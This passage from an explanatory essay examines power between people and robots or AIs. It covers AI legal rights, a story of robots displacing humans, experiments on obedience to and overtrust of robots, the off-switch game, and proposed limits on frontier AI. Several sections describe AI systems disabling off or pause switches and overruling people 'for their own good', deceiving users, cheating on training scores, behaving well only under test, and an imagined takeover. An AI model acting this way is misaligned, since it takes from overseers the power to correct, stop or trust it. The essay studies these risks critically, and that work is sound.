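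Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since no court would survive to enforce it, but courts can enforce small bargains. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it. That partly answers Joanna Bryson's objection that companies would use penniless robot "persons" to avoid liability.

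The total of 1,667 is right only if a bargain years from now is worth as much as one today. If future gains are discounted, an endless series of bargains is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the discount factor from one bargain to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of bargains is enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally mean only that more were needed. With one bargain a day, each side would have to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's or more. With thousands a day, they would need hardly any patience. The proposal therefore works best if trade between people and AIs is fast and constant.

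Peace would also depend on trust. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are weak and people could easily exploit them, since giving up that advantage would show that people meant to keep the peace.

Some evidence from human societies links trade with peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers. Also, none of these cases involved a party that could expect to defeat the other with almost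 no losses.

Peace can be unfair, as another of their examples shows. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from a war and people could expect 4%. People would then do better to accept a peace that left them with only 5%, and the AI would have the upper hand without a war.

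The most serious objection is that AIs could use their new wealth to grow stronger until they no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, and that a later war might be much worse for people than an early one. They would forbid AIs to improve or copy themselves freely, require them to report how they use their computing power, and have people prepare ways to cripple chip production if AIs attacked. They also argue that war is likely without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

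That last argument depends on whether it assumes the right payoffs for attacking and ignoring. If engineers can keep capable machines under control, as Yann LeCun expects, the machines will not be able to start a war, and giving them money would add a danger. Salib and Goldstein reply that a machine that needs only money to become dangerous was never under control, since it could have persuaded someone to give it some. This is plausible for a machine that talks to millions of people, but stealing or begging for money is easier to detect and stop than earning it legally.

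### Losing work and then votes

People could lose the upper hand through the rights meant to keep the peace. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this might end in everyone's death without anyone intending it. The paper presents this as an avoidable possibility, not a forecast.

In the story, humanoid robots become common from 2027. They do the laundry and the accounts, and many people think of them as friends because they listen patiently and keep secrets. People begin to campaign against treating them as slaves, and some places give them the same legal rights as people. AI systems first enter politics as advisers to politicians who practically promise to do whatever the AI recommends. The economy improves, and some countries then let AI systems stand for office.

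By 2030, robots with legal rights are joining the workforce in large numbers. They belong to unions and pledge their earnings to charity, and they soon do almost every job better than people. Robots make and buy most of what the economy produces, so share prices can rise while people grow poorer. They also become a majority of voters. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and factories release pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines. People protest but lack the money and votes to change anything. The machines kill the few who turn to violence, and most of the rest starve.

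The dates look far too early. At the Beijing games in August 2026, humanoids were still failing to pick things up. Some of the steps are also unlikely to follow one another so smoothly. A company that had spent billions on its robots would lose them if they became free, so it would have a strong reason to oppose their freedom. If companies kept ownership, robots could still displace human workers, but the income and much of the power would go to the robots' owners.

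Giving robots the vote would be the hardest step for people to reverse. While people are a majority of voters, they can tax robots and reserve farmland for food, even if hardly anyone has a job. Once robots can vote, people could quickly lose that majority. If there were one robot voter for every 50 human voters, and the number of robots doubled each year, robots would outnumber people in the sixth year. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and many immigrants have secure contracts and property without a vote, so a country could let robots trade without letting them vote. They take no firm position on political rights for AI, but they would deny AIs a right to reproduce, partly because AIs are so easy to copy.

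The woman in her eighties with the care robot already lives without working. Other people's work funds her pension, and she receives it because the law requires it. If robots did that work, her pension could be larger than it is now, as long as people still made the law. If robots made the law, she would depend on their goodwill for her pension, even if they had all gained their money and votes legally.

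## Whether people give way to robots in everyday dealings

A woman who needs a robot's help to get out of the bath may start giving way to it long before any robot has money or a vote. The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) explains why. Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship, so calling someone powerful is meaningless without saying over whom, since a man may dominate his neighbour and obey his boss. In his theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows the more B wants what A can provide, and shrinks the more easily B can get it elsewhere.

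Emerson measured power by how much resistance it could overcome. Suppose the woman hates going to bed at nine but would do it if that were the only way to keep her baths, and would give up the baths rather than stop seeing her sister. The robot, or whoever controls it, then has enough power to set her bedtime but not enough to keep her sister away, even if nobody ever tries to do either. The robot's strength matters only because it makes the robot useful to her.

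She has some power too. A robot designed to prevent falls works only if she wears its sensor, and the company that supplies it wants her monthly fee. But a company with 50,000 customers will hardly notice losing one. The company can also end the service. In December 2024 the American company Embodied told families who had bought Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800, that it was closing and that the robots would probably soon stop working.

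In Emerson's theory, such a relationship can become more equal in four ways. The woman could want the robot's help less, perhaps by settling for a wash at the sink. She could find other help, such as a nurse or a second supplier. The company could come to value her more, for instance because other customers follow her advice. Or she and the other customers could act together, so the company could no longer replace one of them with another.

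A fifth response, which Emerson calls cost reduction, doesn't change who has power. The weaker party changes her values until the demands stop hurting. After two winters indoors, the woman may decide that she never much liked going out. Her contentment would then be poor evidence that she and the robot had equal power.

### Orders from a robot 58 cm tall

Pettit's eyeball test concerns whether people have good reason to defer, but psychologists can also measure whether they actually do. James Young and Derek Cormier of the University of Manitoba describe one such experiment in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). They asked people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes and told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. If someone tried to stop, the supervisor responded with up to four increasingly firm phrases, ending with "The experiment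 requires that you continue."

An actor in a lab coat supervised half the participants, and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice, supervised the others. Most of them could have lifted the Nao. The actor kept 86% of people working to the end, compared with 46% for the Nao. People argued with the Nao and offered it compromises, and some kept working even though they thought it might be broken.

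Each group had only about 14 people, so the exact percentages mean little. But *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of these experiments in which, again, about half of people went on with a tedious job after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy made a detectable difference. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience depends on how much authority people think the robot has. The robot had a good deal of authority in these experiments because a university had put it in charge, and some participants may have been obeying the university.

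Robots can also be less persuasive when they have authority. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had Pepper, a friendly-faced humanoid, suggest answers to difficult memory and attention tasks. Pepper either ran the whole experiment alone or was introduced as a helper by a human researcher who was in charge. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a helper, but when in charge it persuaded only about 45% of the women and 25% of the men. The difference between the sexes is uncertain because the study had only 32 participants. Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for agreement than when it threatened to take money away.

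These findings can be reconciled because the participants were in different situations. Those in the Nao study had agreed to help with an experiment and found it awkward to quit. Those in the Pepper study had to decide whose answer was right, and a robot's rank is no reason to think its memory is good. Other work is just as mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one experiment in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to outrank the experimenter, and another in which they were reluctant to accept punishment from a robot.

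Being bigger doesn't help robots much in getting people to comply either. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a wheeled table into a room where a student was waiting after another task. A tablet on the table invited the student to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. Students answered an average of 133 questions when the table was 95 cm tall, but only 81 when it was 132 cm tall, and the taller table made them more uncomfortable. The study had 44 students, the result only just reached statistical significance, and a hidden researcher was driving the table with a games controller. Still, it suggests that the greater compliance taller people usually get may not carry over to robots.

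### Following a robot that may be wrong

Sometimes people follow a robot because they think it knows better. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this with a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked door they had come in by.

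Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot during an emergency, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. The team tried harsher variations with 16 more volunteers. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Paul Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 volunteers left through the marked exit.

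Most of them were students in a university building, and some may have guessed that nobody would let them get hurt. It is also reasonable to follow a rescue robot that someone has presumably tested. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes another evacuation trial, in which the robot influenced only about 12% of people to follow it. Wagner, who had worked on the fire experiment, warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real emergencies.

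*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) reports a calmer experiment, closer to the situation in the woman's flat. The researchers showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells its user to take some medicine at four o'clock, but the user remembers the time as five. They asked the viewers what they would do in the user's place. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's.

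In some versions the robot explained itself by showing that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad on the family's shared account. About 35% of the people who saw this thought another person had most likely altered the information, compared with 5% of those who got no explanation. But the explanation didn't significantly affect which time they chose. People often went along with the robot even when they suspected a fault or interference.

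Nobody in the study had to take any medicine, and a digital schedule is often more reliable than memory. Still, it is worrying that the suspicion of interference mattered so little, because a relative or burglar who got into the schedule could change what an old woman takes and when, and she might well blame her own memory.

### Outvoted by robots

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny what they could plainly see if everyone else did. Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated his experiments with robots in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). Participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the three others at the table all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke.

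The researchers split 60 adults equally into three groups, who answered alone, with three human actors, or with three small humanoid robots. The actors made adults much less accurate, and 83% of the wrong answers matched the actors' answers. The robots had no detectable effect on adults. But children aged seven to nine got about 87% of the answers right alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of their mistakes on the crucial rounds matched the robots' answers.

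The experiment included only 43 children. None of them faced human actors, so it can't show whether robots sway children as much as other children do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots into their school. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a robot will usually have an owner, who may use it to exert pressure. They add that adults might conform to adult-sized robots.

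Adults conform more to robots when they are unsure of the answer. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people are less likely to go along with robots than with humans on simple visual tasks, but robots have more influence on uncertain ones, such as judging someone's emotions. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that watching a humanoid persuade another machine changed people's tastes more than when the humanoid tried to persuade them directly. A household with several talking devices could produce that effect without anyone planning it.

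A woman deciding from her window whether the pavement is too icy is making an uncertain judgement. She can't see how slippery it is in the way she can see that one line is longer than another.

### Robots that can hold a conversation

The Nao that supervised the file-renaming could say only four phrases. Newer robots can use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer almost anything a person says. The best recent evidence on how far people trust such programs comes from experiments without a robot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of their answers with an adviser by text. The researchers secretly instructed some AI advisers to argue for the right answer every time and others for the wrong one.

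People who were told the correct answer after each conversation soon learned which adviser to trust. By the last question, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. People who weren't told the answers didn't learn this. They followed the adviser that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65% of the time.

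The questions were hard. Students in a trial run got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so it made sense to listen to an adviser at first. People would presumably trust a bad adviser less on subjects they know well, such as their own street or grandchildren. But much of a care robot's advice is about things its owner can't easily check. If it says the pavement is too icy and she stays in, she never finds out whether the advice was wrong.

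Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Robots running on language models flatter people readily. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a preliminary study, a Pepper robot controlled by a language model paid compliments throughout and avoided criticism, whether or not people followed its suggestions. Some people who worked with a chatty robot in *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) felt an "obligation" to respond to it. When one of them asked whether it was the robot that stood near a certain archway, it made up an answer, saying that it probably was.

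*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots that use language models, concludes that these models often make overtrust worse, partly because people expect a robot that behaves like a human to be more reliable than it is. The earlier finding that people trust robots too readily therefore still stands, and conversation may make the effect stronger. However, studies often still use tiny samples. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), for example, recruited 17 students and researchers from the building where the experiment took place.

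The recent work is more informative about advice than about orders. A Nao with a language model could respond to people's reasons for wanting to stop, which might lead more of them to continue. But people could also persuade it to let them stop. Some of the original participants continued because they assumed that the robot couldn't understand an objection, a reason that would no longer apply.

### Feeling outdone

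People who feel threatened by capable robots might give way to them out of fear, or might refuse to have them in the house. Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck (2017) showed people videos of robots that seemed either autonomous or not. Those who saw the autonomous robots felt a greater threat to practical interests such as jobs and safety, and to their sense that human beings are special. They also viewed robots in general more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research.

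In 2016, Yogeeswaran and other colleagues tested whether people feel more threatened by robots that can outperform them. They showed participants either an android, which looks very human, or a more mechanical humanoid. Participants who were told that such robots could beat people at various physical and mental tasks found the android more threatening than the humanoid. Those who were told nothing about ability found the two about equally threatening. Outperforming people therefore seems to make a robot more threatening mostly when it also looks human.

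In these experiments, the people who felt threatened wanted less robotics research, which is closer to resistance than to submission. Saunderson and Nejat also suggest that people may have resisted the robot in charge because it threatened their autonomy. A robot that seems weak and friendly may therefore gain more influence than one that seems powerful, because people have less reason to be wary of it.

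Older people's reactions to robots may be especially hard to interpret. Goldie Nejat told Popular Science that the older people her team visits in care homes and private homes often do everything the robot asks and say they enjoyed it, but then add that "the robot's not for me". Nejat thinks they don't want to admit that they need help. In Emerson's terms, they may be denying a dependence that already exists, which would make them less likely to arrange an alternative.

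### Abilities that people can't see

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that people often cannot give informed consent to dealing with a social robot, meaning one designed to communicate through humanlike or animal-like behaviour. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A social robot's face, voice and movements set off social instincts that people cannot simply switch off.
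2. These features lead people to expect roughly human abilities, but the robot may have far greater ones that nobody can see.
3. People expect influence to run both ways, whereas the robot can affect them without their affecting it as they would another person.
4. Informed consent requires people to understand these facts and be able to act on them.
5. Telling people the facts does not reliably change how they respond, so it is not enough for consent.

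Their example of step 2 is a sales robot. A human salesperson notices a customer's shoes and accent, while the robot could track the customer's tiny facial movements with high-speed cameras and search everything the customer has posted in public. It could also close its eyes, as if to give someone privacy, and keep watching through a camera somewhere else. The philosopher John Danaher regards this kind of deception as a betrayal, because people let their guard down. He is less troubled by a robot that only pretends to see, since people who overestimate it will at worst be too careful. Berzuk and colleagues answer that overestimating a robot can also lead people to trust it too much.

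Step 3 fits Emerson's equation, which implies that the woman has no power over a robot that doesn't depend on her for anything. Her anger and disappointment may not affect it, whereas a human carer who bullied her might feel ashamed or worry about what the neighbours would think. The step needs some qualification for robots that run on language models, because users often talk these programs into things. But even a robot that can be swayed by a clever argument doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and the woman may not be good at making such arguments.

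The evidence for step 5 is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who got a full explanation chose the robot's time about as often as the others, but Jones and colleagues' participants became much more careful once they could see that the adviser had been wrong. A record of the robot's mistakes on the same kind of question might therefore do a lot more than a label such as "this is only a machine", which probably does little. Even that record could fail under pressure, since people in the staged fire followed a robot they had already seen get lost.

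Berzuk and colleagues want designers to match a robot's appearance to its abilities as far as possible, and to confine any mismatch to matters that would hardly affect a person's decision to use it. They do not conclude that social robots should be banned. They also compare robot companies to bars, which have a legal duty to protect drinkers because they profit from selling more alcohol, which weakens drinkers' judgement. A company that profits from a robot's charm could owe its customers a similar duty of care. This seems a better remedy than longer consent forms, because it could protect an 85-year-old who doesn't understand facial tracking.

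### Refusing, ignoring and bullying robots

People sometimes stand up to robots. NDTV's *If a little humanoid robot begged you to not shut it off* describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers asked 89 volunteers to switch off a Nao robot after doing some tasks with it. The robot begged about half of them to leave it on. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), these people took about three times as long to decide, and 13 of them left it running. The other 30 or so switched it off despite its pleas. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* also covers a 2007 experiment in which everyone eventually switched the robot off.

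Surprise may explain some of the reluctance, since people were more likely to leave the Nao on if it had behaved like a plain machine before it started begging. If so, pleading would work less well on owners who had heard it before, although a company could keep changing the words.

Children can be much rougher. In 2015 Dražen Brščić and colleagues described how unaccompanied children in a Japanese shopping mall blocked a robot's way, kicked it and hit it, and ignored its requests to stop. The engineers got the best results by programming the robot to head for the nearest adults when a group of unaccompanied children approached. That same year, someone in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked across Canada with help from strangers.

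Even a very strong robot, such as a driverless car, may have no influence over people. The car weighs about two tonnes and could kill anyone who stepped in front of it, but its makers have programmed it to stop, so a pedestrian who knows this can walk out and make it wait. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport, predicted in 2018 that pedestrians would get the upper hand over such cars in cities for this reason. Pedestrians are more careful around human drivers, who might be drunk or looking at a phone.

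This is good evidence against the idea that people will automatically submit to stronger machines, but weaker evidence about people who rely on robots. The children in the mall wanted only amusement from the robot, and the pedestrian doesn't need the car. By Emerson's rule, neither machine had any power over them, regardless of its weight. A woman who needs her care robot to get out of the bath still needs it after she kicks it, and if it has a camera, her daughter or the company may find out what she did.

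Her situation would also differ from that of the volunteers in nearly all these experiments, who met a robot once, for an hour or so. Living with one for years might teach her when to ignore it, as Jones and colleagues' participants learned from feedback. It might also leave her less able to manage alone, and her friends might get out of the habit of helping.

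## Whether people can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves

A woman who relies heavily on her care robot still has some control over it as long as she can switch it off. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that even if machines came to think more intelligently than people, people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Russell and three colleagues therefore looked for a goal that would give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

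### The off-switch game

In the model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot's goal is to do what is best for one person, but it is unsure what that is. They assume that she can't write down everything she cares about, which is true of most people. Suppose the robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. If the papers are rubbish, clearing them away is worth +10 to her. If they include her late husband's letters, it is worth −20. The robot moves first and has three options:

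- **Act:** it throws the papers out without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its switch.
- **Switch itself off:** nothing happens, which is worth 0.
- **Wait:** it tells her what it plans to do, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action to her, *U*, as a random number that she knows but the robot does not. If she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting for her decision is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The best the robot can do without her is max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, because her choice removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

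If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the papers are rubbish, throwing them out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for her answer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best to ask her and keep its off switch working.

The result requires the robot to treat her pressing the switch as evidence that the plan was bad, but it doesn't require the robot to be fond of her or afraid of her. If the robot treated a shutdown as equally likely whether the plan was good or bad, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

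### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the robot is 98% sure that the papers are rubbish. Throwing them out is worth 9.4, and waiting for her answer is worth 9.8 if she is always right, so her advice adds only 0.4. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, which is more than 9.4 only if she is wrong less than about 4% of the time. If she is wrong once in 20 times, the robot would serve her better by throwing the papers out without waiting for her answer.

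| Chance that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child an off switch, because the car is better able than the toddler to determine what it should be doing. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A robot should therefore not overrule an old woman because she has a bad hip, though severe dementia might be a reason to.

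A more intelligent machine would probably be more certain of its estimates, which moves it down the table. People would also find its plans harder to judge, which raises their error rate. Both effects weaken its reason to defer, so the machines that worry people most would have the least reason to leave their switches alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a robot that has to estimate people's wishes from what they tell it. If people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The 98% row shows that some uncertainty may still not be enough.

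When a robot in this model overrules the person, it does so for her own good, and on average it is right, so it acts like Sparrow's kindly master rather than a rebel.

### Why a more intelligent machine might still wait

One reply is that a robot can be highly intelligent without knowing what somebody wants. It may not know, for example, whether a woman still reads her husband's letters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that even a robot that knew her values perfectly could make a disastrous choice because it lacked some other fact that she knows.

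This is a good reply for a new robot, but a weaker one for a robot that has lived with her for five years and heard every telephone call. In the model, her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that has learned all it can from people has no reason to consult them about its remaining doubts.

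Designers could instead make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. This gives it a stronger reason to wait but makes it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that asks about every small decision will not sell well. Designers can also get the robot's starting beliefs wrong. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine with mistaken assumptions about what people might want can ignore their attempts to shut it down.

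Another possibility is to improve the person's judgement. If the robot lays the papers out on the table and explains what it found, her error rate might fall from 5% to 3%, and the robot that is 98% sure would do best to wait after all. Explanations could help people supervise plans they could never have devised. But a machine that can explain well can usually persuade well too, and people often follow a confident adviser that is wrong. If the robot can talk her into anything, it can't use her consent as evidence that it is right.

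People could also put the switch where the robot can't reach it, so that shutting the robot down doesn't depend on what it works out. That is a sensible precaution for a household robot, which needs a charging point and usually a connection to its maker. It is less reliable against a machine that can break into computers or recruit human helpers. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that shutting such systems down is harder than it sounds. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he expects AIs to have advantages in hacking, politics, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

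A more immediate difficulty, according to Christiano, is that companies don't build AI the way the off-switch game assumes. He says that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The mixed results of shutdown tests are a better guide to existing models than the game, which describes a robot that people might learn to build.

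### An objective that preserves human power

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, published a different design in August 2026. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* doesn't try to work out what anyone actually wants. It tries to keep people able to get whatever they *might* want, and measures their power roughly as follows:

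1. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the chance that a person would reach it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes. Goals that take longer count for less.
2. It squares each chance, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is her power in bits.
3. It combines everyone's power in a way that gives most weight to the people who have least, and then does something similar across time and across uncertain futures.

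If a woman is certain to reach whichever of four places she chooses, the squared probabilities add up to 4 and she has 2 bits of power. If her lift is unreliable and each trip has only a 50% chance of succeeding, they add up to 1 and she has 0 bits. Squaring therefore gives more weight to options that people can count on.

The third step matters when owners would use robots against other people. Under one setting that Heitzig and Potham allow, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two things. Robots with this objective would be poor soldiers for a dictator. But a dictator wouldn't buy such robots, so somebody would have to require manufacturers to build them this way.

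Heitzig and Potham work out what the robot would do in some very simple situations. It would ask for confirmation before carrying out an order that might be a mistake. In one example, where people err 10% of the time, it would obey after receiving the order and one confirmation. It would promise in advance how it would respond to orders, because this helps people plan. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives.

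The robot may disable its pause button if people would press it too often, or if they would lose too much power while the robot was off. The second exception is troubling for the woman who can't get out of the bath alone, because the more she depends on the robot, the stronger its reason to stop her from pausing it, even though it is trying to protect her power. On an icy morning, it would also weigh the pleasure of going out against all the choices she would lose if she broke her hip, and it might still block her way out.

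The design avoids one weakness of the off-switch game. Its robot takes orders because giving orders is one way people reach their goals, and it never estimates what they want in a way that could replace those orders. Learning more about a person's tastes would therefore not make that person's instructions redundant. But the robot still relies on its own model of the world and of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

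Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot may gain power without seeking it. Suppose it does scientific research to help people and tells them everything it finds. If people can't understand some of the findings, the robot gains more from the research than they do. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if human power grows too. It is a problem for keeping the upper hand, because people could have twice as many options as before and still lose every conflict with a machine whose options had grown a hundredfold.

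They also warn that the robot might deceive people. If two neighbours would both be better off cooperating but each expects the other to cheat, the robot might give them false beliefs about each other to get them to cooperate. It would do so only if this increased the neighbours' power, as the robot measures it.

### Limiting how far ahead machines may get

Those designs are meant to work even if a machine is far more intelligent than the people it serves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the proposal's two principles are that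 the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. Sparrow made a similar argument about friendly machines. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and people become more capable.

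In *People must remain in control of the future*, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is probably right if each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, but his criticism is too harsh if somebody other than the developer decides.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, which they call loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

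Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises figures published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics after an upgrade. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

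This is a reason to stop before that range, and also to doubt that anyone can choose the right stopping point in advance. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports Pachocki's answer, which is that developers should not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

But perplexity is an odd way to measure a limit defined relative to people. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next word several years ago, when they were much worse at most other things. Researchers can use loss to compare models with each other, but not to measure how far a model is ahead of the people who have to supervise it.

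### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that AI must not build better AI without human oversight. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code or behaving well, and this can make it far more capable without changing its loss.

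Figures from Kaplan's article in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, show how much this matters. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

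A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it becomes a target. A limit on the first stage of training could lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores and pursue the wrong goals, the behaviour that worries Christiano.

Kaplan adds that among Anthropic's recent models, those with more extensive first-stage training had lower, and so better, scores on automated tests for misalignment, ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that the more capable models are also better at recognising a test, so they may behave well only when they think they are being tested.

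These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also accepts part of Pachocki's case for caution about the first stage. Models with stronger first-stage training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan prefers alternatives such as tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

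All of this is much less settled than the limits on how hard a robot may hit someone. An engineer can measure a robot's force by running it into a sensor, and the robot can't notice the sensor and hit more gently in response. Capping machines' intelligence also faces a moral objection that force limits don't, because it may wrong advanced machines if they turn out to be persons, as Arvan fears.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

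Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to enforce some of these measures. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a US law requiring leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit resident evaluators. The law would let the government block dangerous training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the five measures in his proposal as a minimum.

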